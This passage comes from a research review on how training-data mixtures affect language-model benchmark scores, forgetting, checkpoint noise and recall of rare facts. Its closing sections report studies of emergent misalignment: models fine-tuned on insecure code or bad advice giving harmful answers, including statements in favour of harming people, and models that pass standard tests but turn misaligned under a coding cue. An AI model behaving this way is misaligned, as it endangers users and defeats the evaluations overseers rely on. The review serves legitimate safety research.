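The advantage of using some forecast is therefore clearer than the advantage of one law over another. The two best mixtures differ by only 0.6 points, and much of that could come from HumanEval, where a gap of 3 points is about five problems. The capacity-aware mixture also had the highest average on benchmarks that the researchers had not used to choose it.

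Information about training data can also help predict the scores of existing models. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu and colleagues) predicted the scores of 92 open models, first from size and token count alone, then with details of their data and architecture added. The table shows the average error in percentage points. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

| Benchmark | Size and tokens only | With data and architecture |
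|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| HumanEval | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| GSM8K | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| MMLU | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| HellaSwag | 3.9 | 3.2 |

The additional details reduced the error by 3 to 28 per cent across all the benchmarks. Apart from scale, the most influential details mostly described the data, such as the share of code. These gains are modest, and an error of 7 points on HumanEval is too large to distinguish many competing models. Knowing the domains improved the predictions of Hamidieh and colleagues' formula much more, but they predicted loss rather than how many problems a model would solve, and many of their models came from experiments that deliberately varied the data. Developers also rarely publish their exact mixtures. Liu and colleagues partly made up for this by having each model write thousands of texts from an empty prompt and sorting these by domain.

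### What can be forecast now

Average loss is the easiest result to forecast. Forecasts of it for data mixtures had errors of 1 or 2 per cent, and *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* describes a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute.

Researchers can also forecast which data will be better for many familiar tasks if they measure the small models in the right way. Magnusson and colleagues measured the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, instead of the share of answers it gets right. They then ranked more than 80 per cent of dataset pairs correctly for MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests, using only 0.01 per cent of the compute of the largest models, which is about enough to train a model with 10 million parameters.

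The same change did not help with two mathematics tests, where predictions of the largest models' scores remained little better than guessing. Prediction accuracy rose above 80 per cent only when the researchers also judged the largest models by the probability they assigned to the correct answer. Small runs could therefore show which data made models assign more probability to correct solutions, but not which data would help a one-billion-parameter model solve more problems. The same problem is likely for skills with little coverage in the data, because small models barely begin to learn them.

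Thresholds, like the one in Gu and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies, are even harder to forecast. A smooth law fitted only to mixtures below the threshold would predict almost no benefit from adding more biographies, even past the threshold.

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, found a similar threshold for a skill that combines two kinds of data. Their models had to add a digit shown in an image to a digit spoken in a recording and give the last digit of the sum. Adding unpaired images and recordings never improved this skill. The loss stayed at the level of guessing until training included about 2,900 different pairs, shown about 40,000 times in total. The researchers then wrote a law with a separate term for skills that need both kinds of data. Its error was 3.2 per cent, compared with 10.4 per cent for adapted versions of earlier laws. But they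 designed the law for these experiments, and a developer would have to know in advance which skills need such a term.

The threshold can also vary by chance. In another of their experiments, models judged whether a sentence correctly described two photographs, and some runs never improved on guessing. The typical run needed about 2,550 pairs to start learning, but runs varied so widely that about a third would need fewer than 1,000 or more than 6,500. For a skill like this, even an accurate law could give only the probability that a given run will learn it.

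## Where a model trained on mixed data is unreliable

A developer who chooses a data mixture for its predicted average score can still end up with a model that is worse at a task its users need, because the average can rise while the score on one task falls. Scores on individual tasks also fluctuate until the end of training. The model still has trouble recalling facts that rarely appear in its training data, and a little fine-tuning on one subject can change how it behaves on many others.

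### Averages that hide losses

Suppose a developer replaces some general web text with mathematics and code, and the scores change as in this invented table.

| Test | Old mixture | New mixture | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 60 | 68 | +8 |
| Programming | 45 | 51 | +6 |
| Science questions | 70 | 72 | +2 |
| Reading comprehension | 75 | 76 | +1 |
| Factual recall | 50 | 43 | −7 |
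| Average | 60 | 62 | +2 |

A developer who looked only at the average would adopt the new mixture, although factual recall has fallen by 7 points. If the evaluation had not included a test of factual recall, the average would have risen by more than 4 points and the developer would have missed the loss. Real declines can be larger. In one case, selecting web pages for HellaSwag more than halved the score on TriviaQA.

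One safeguard is to report the largest decline. *InstructReplay* (2026) studies how to teach a model new facts without damaging its other abilities. It reports the mean decline over five benchmarks, counting improvements as zero, and the largest decline on any of them. For the invented scores, the mean decline would be 1.4 points and the largest would be 7.

The average also depends on which tests developers leave out. Ettinger and colleagues removed BoolQ from the tests they used to develop Olmo 3 because models kept switching which of its two answers they favoured. They kept CruxEval, a test of predicting what code will do, but reported it separately because it was so noisy. Excluding noisy tests makes small improvements in the average easier to see, but the average no longer reflects worse performance on the excluded tasks.

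Well-regarded data can be worse for some tasks. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3.36 billion parameters, each on 60 billion tokens from one of three web collections. Either DCLM or FineWeb-Edu, the two newer collections, gave the best score on six of eight tests, but both did worse than the older C4 on the other two, HellaSwag and PIQA. *Register Always Matters* (2025) sorted web text by type and found that including opinion pieces greatly raised scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. A filter for educational content might well discard opinion pieces.

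Even a steady score on a single test can hide losses, because a model that forgets 15 facts and learns 15 others scores the same. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore counted both the questions that changed from right to wrong after further training and those that changed from wrong to right. They used 12 benchmarks to test nearly 30 combinations of model and training. Reasoning training that started from a base model corrected many answers in mathematics and logic. Usually few right answers became wrong, but a moderate number did in general knowledge and many did in culture.

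Some of these changes are luck, because a model that guesses may be right once and wrong the next time. The researchers subtract an estimate of the lucky changes from right to wrong,

(1 − a) / (k − 1) × (1 − a′),

where a and a′ are the accuracy before and after training and k is the number of options. This correction is probably too small. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 40, both before and after training. It scores about 70 each time, and on average 7.5 answers change from right to wrong although the model has forgotten nothing. The formula subtracts only 3, because it treats a question that the model guessed the first time as no more likely than any other to go wrong the second time. Part of the measured forgetting may therefore be noise, especially in subjects where models guess often.

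As in reinforcement learning, some apparent losses are only changes in format. Harmon and colleagues noticed that models with extra training on code might answer a simple question and then keep writing code. *CapTrack* (2026), which tested models after post-training on law or medicine, found the largest declines in robustness and default behaviour. Tests of general knowledge would not detect much of these changes.

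### Scores that change between checkpoints

A developer normally releases one checkpoint, so the model's scores depend partly on when training stopped. In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) tracked seven LLM-jp models, with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, as they trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and code. They tested checkpoints, mostly several hundred to a thousand steps apart, on nine types of task. Scores improved in the long run, but on every type except translation they fluctuated between checkpoints, even near the end of training. The table shows some results for the largest model over the last fifth of its checkpoints, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

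| Type of task | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 50.7 | 2.9 |
| Entity linking | 40.3 | 2.5 |
| Exam questions | 54.7 | 2.1 |
| Reading comprehension | 82.0 | 1.7 |
| Question answering | 57.9 | 1.2 |
| Mathematics | 26.1 | 0.5 |
| Overall | 47.7 | 0.6 |

If the multiple-choice scores followed a normal curve, two of these checkpoints picked at random would differ by more than 4 points about a third of the time. Some of that difference could be steady improvement, but a developer who released the highest-scoring of ten checkpoints might mostly be choosing a lucky one. With a standard deviation of 2.9, the best of ten would score about 4.5 points above the average by chance alone.

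The overall score varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. This is roughly what we would expect if the swings on different types of task were unrelated and partly cancelled out. If all the scores rose and fell together, the standard deviation would be well over 1 point. Neighbouring checkpoints therefore seem to differ more in which tasks they do well than in general ability, and the average doesn't show this either.

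Many individual answers also switched repeatedly between right and wrong, long after early training. Larger models were not consistently steadier, so increasing model size alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

Averaging the parameters of neighbouring checkpoints, in groups of 2 to 20, raised the overall score from 47.7 to 48.3 in one setting and lowered its standard deviation from 0.6 to 0.4. It steadied the multiple-choice scores less than one might expect. Their standard deviation was still between 2.3 and 2.5 in three of the settings, but averaging just two checkpoints should bring it down to about 2.1 if their errors were independent. The swings probably last for several checkpoints at a time. Taking a majority vote among the checkpoints' answers made individual answers steadier than averaging did, but voting only works with a fixed set of options and requires running every checkpoint.

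In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) report that ARC-Challenge scores spanned 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of models with one billion parameters. They trained 20 more models with different initial parameters or data orders, and found that tests whose scores swung more between late checkpoints also varied more between runs. Comparing late checkpoints therefore takes little compute and helps to judge whether the difference between two mixtures is likely to be real. Small models' average scores on 30 tests ranked 68.9 per cent of dataset pairs correctly, and averaging those scores over several late checkpoints raised this to 71.3 per cent.

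### Facts that the data seldom mentions

Language models do better on material that is common in their training data. Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, describe early evidence from Razeghi and colleagues (2022) and Kandpal and colleagues (2023). Models were more often right about arithmetic with common numbers, and about people and things that appeared often in their training data. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "long-tail knowledge" for all rarely mentioned information, including niche expertise and languages with little text online. When asked about such material, models frequently give a fluent false answer instead of expressing uncertainty.

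The gap remains in much stronger models. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) had models write about rivers, disasters and cars, and rated the factual accuracy of the text from 0 to 1. GPT-5 scored 0.74 to 0.88 on well-known examples and 0.50 to 0.63 on rare ones. A Llama model scored 0.39 on well-known rivers and 0.15 on rare ones, and 0.48 on well-known disasters and 0.18 on rare ones, but it scored slightly higher on rare cars than on well-known ones.

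A subject's popularity can also affect omissions and incorrect statements in opposite ways. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 produced 47 per cent of the expected facts about the most popular subjects and 34 per cent about the least popular. But 62 per cent of its statements about the most popular subjects were correct, compared with 69 per cent for the least popular. For DeepSeek V3.2, both figures rose with popularity.

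A model may fail on a rare fact because it never learned the fact or because it can't retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it when given the preceding text of the article, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question. They counted it as known if the model could usually answer all four questions about it without that text, two asking for the fact in the article's order and two in reverse.

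Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5 per cent of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5 per cent from the least-viewed fifth. It could recall 84.6 per cent of the stored popular facts but only 63.3 per cent of the stored rare ones. When the model could reason before answering, recall improved by 20.1 points for the rare facts and 11.3 for the popular ones, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

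Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as stored if the model passed either of two easy tasks, but as known only if it passed all four harder ones. The easy tasks leave little room for a gap between popular and rare facts, because models pass them for nearly every fact, and the surrounding text may help a model guess. The comparison may therefore overstate how much of the problem is retrieval. But reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts that reasoning models couldn't recall directly, and at most 20 per cent of those not stored, so the distinction between stored and unstored facts does seem real.

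A model's recall of a fact can also depend on whether the question follows the order in which an article states it. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of stored facts when the question followed the article's order and 74 per cent when the question reversed it. Reversing the order did not generally make recall harder with multiple-choice questions. The same document can therefore be more useful for one question about a fact than for another.

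Smaller models often fail to store rare facts, as the experiments on learning thresholds would suggest. *LMEnt* (2025) trained models of several sizes on the same Wikipedia text. The larger models were better at facts that appeared in at least 100 passages but hardly better at rarer ones. Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that the largest models do store most of the rare facts on Wikipedia, but Wikipedia is unusually well covered in training data. These models may still lack facts found only in local records or specialist manuals.

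### Why resemblance is a poor predictor of success

If rare facts are difficult for a model, we might expect it to do well on any task that resembles its training data. Yauney and colleagues tested this with models trained on the Pile or C4, both mostly in English. When they translated one task into several languages, a model trained on the Pile did best on the English version, which most resembled its training data.

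The relation disappeared across different tasks. For the same model, none of six measures of similarity correlated significantly with its scores on a varied set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. The strongest correlation for any model was −0.67, between a measure of dissimilarity and the scores of an instruction-trained model, but it was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The set of tasks was small, so the comparison could have missed a moderate relation. Within a task, questions that closely resembled a training document were no easier than the others.

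Another of their tests shows that a model can be unreliable even on text that resembles its training data, if the question is too difficult. A model can often tell whether a post comes from a forum about bicycles or one about theoretical computer science. When the researchers asked instead whether a post was written before or after noon, accuracy was no better than chance, although the text resembled the training data just as closely.

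Resemblance is more informative when the test stays the same and the training data changes. Kim and colleagues compared the words in each collection with the words in each test, using

−Σ Q(w) log P(w),

where Q(w) is the share of word w in the test and P(w) is its share in the training data. The result is lower when words that are common in the test are also common in the training data. On every one of ten tests, collections with a lower value gave higher scores.

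The researchers used this measure to select the fifth of FineWeb-Edu that best matched seven tests combined. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on that selection averaged 61.9 on those tests, compared with 59.1 for one trained on a random selection. On four other tests, the averages were 43.4 and 42.6, a difference within the variation between runs. The measure also did not rank the collections correctly on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English. Resemblance can therefore help a developer choose data for a known test, but it poorly predicts which new tasks a model will handle well.

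### When narrow training changes behaviour elsewhere

The failures described so far concern what a model can do, but fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also change how it tends to behave in quite different situations. Betley and colleagues discovered the best-known case in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including statements in favour of harming people. They called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that is harmful, deceptive or otherwise contrary to what the developers intended.

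*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that, after fine-tuning on flawed code, about 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected for their interesting results, compared with 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is a better estimate of how often the behaviour appears. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show it, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. In another control, described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. The misalignment largely disappeared, so the code's apparent purpose evidently mattered more than the code itself.

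Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect again in GPT-4o, but less consistently in open models. They fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on secure or insecure code, with two random seeds each. Only two models, both above 200 billion parameters, became more misaligned with insecure code on both seeds, and three others did on one seed. The misalignment usually appeared late in training. At the last checkpoint where misalignment did not differ significantly from that of the secure-code model, the models had on average learned 93 per cent of the intended coding task. Stopping early might therefore prevent much of the harm, although a difference too small to detect could already be present.

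### Bad behaviour follows the type of task

Insecure code is only one kind of harmful data, and it seems to be a weak cause of misalignment in smaller models. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) produced high rates of misalignment in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters by using bad answers in ordinary language. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four types of task (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). For each of the 12 combinations, they fine-tuned a model on 4,100 misaligned answers and tested it on all 12 to measure transfer. Another language model rated the models' answers, and only coherent answers could count as misaligned.

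Misalignment usually spread further across subjects than across types of task. A model trained on bad medical tutoring, for example, would tend to give bad tutoring in finance and sport too. Advice and tutoring also affected each other strongly, perhaps because both tell the user what to do. In OLMo 3, the average misalignment rate over all 12 tests ranged from 24 per cent after training on summaries to 63 per cent after training on tutoring. It varied much less with the subject of the training data, from 46 to 48 per cent.

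In one exception, sharing the subject seems to have mattered more than sharing the task. The researchers trained a Qwen model to imitate one that was misaligned on medical tutoring. The Qwen model gave misaligned answers to 75 per cent of requests for medical advice and 45 per cent of requests for financial tutoring.

Part of the pattern may arise because some requests are easier to answer harmfully than others. An open question about a risky investment allows a plausible but dangerous answer, while a bad summary of a mathematical passage is likely to be wrong but harmless. But this difference depends only on the test, so it can't explain why models usually do worst on a given test after training on the matching type of task.

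The researchers also built an artificial version where they could control these differences. They trained a small model from scratch on made-up sequences, where every task had two valid kinds of answer, and then taught it to give only the first kind. Ten steps of training on the second kind, for one task in one domain, raised the share of second-kind answers by 84 to 93 points for that task in all five domains, including one that had almost nothing in common with the training domain. On the other tasks, the share rose by about zero to 78 points, with the largest increases on tasks whose answers were selected in a similar way.

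### Why misbehaviour can spread further than skill

This spread is much wider than the transfer of some skills in post-training, where only training on logic problems led to high logic scores. A likely reason is that models can already write harmful text, so training only has to elicit it, but they often can't yet solve the logic puzzles.

Several experiments support this view. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that fine-tuning on four unrelated kinds of harmful data relied on the same few directions in a model's activations, and that these directions existed before fine-tuning. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. The directions seem to represent a persona, a character the model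 learned to imitate from its training text.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features to web pages about villains, domination and harmful agents. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on generated questions and answers with the same content did. Presumably, training on text about a villain affects a model differently from training on a villain's answers to a user.

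A single persona doesn't fully explain why misalignment varies with the type of task. Fine-tuning may make the persona more likely mainly in situations that call for a response similar to the fine-tuning examples. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on a prompt before fine-tuning could help predict how badly it would answer that prompt afterwards, so some of the unevenness exists before fine-tuning.

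Another explanation is that fine-tuning weakens earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial behaviour deteriorated more, although they note that this may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. The two explanations are compatible, because safety training may normally keep a harmful persona from appearing. Misalignment was also easy to repair in Askin and colleagues' experiments. For most combinations of subject and task, training on good answers from that combination alone brought misalignment close to zero, whichever combination had caused it.

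Preventing the problem by checking the data is harder. Kowal and colleagues used influence scores to rank examples in datasets that were half harmless and half harmful. Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining substantially reduced the unwanted trait, but some harmful examples had much more effect than others, so the label "harmful" is only a rough guide to an example's effect. Harmless-looking data can also produce unwanted traits. Askin and colleagues trained a Llama model on a misaligned model's answers after filtering out the bad ones, and 30 per cent of the Llama model's own answers were still misaligned, compared with 52 per cent for the original model.

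Standard tests may also miss misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained models on insecure code mixed with examples of helpful and harmless behaviour. The models appeared aligned in standard tests, but the misalignment returned when an instruction set up a coding context. There was more of it when the mixture contained more insecure code.
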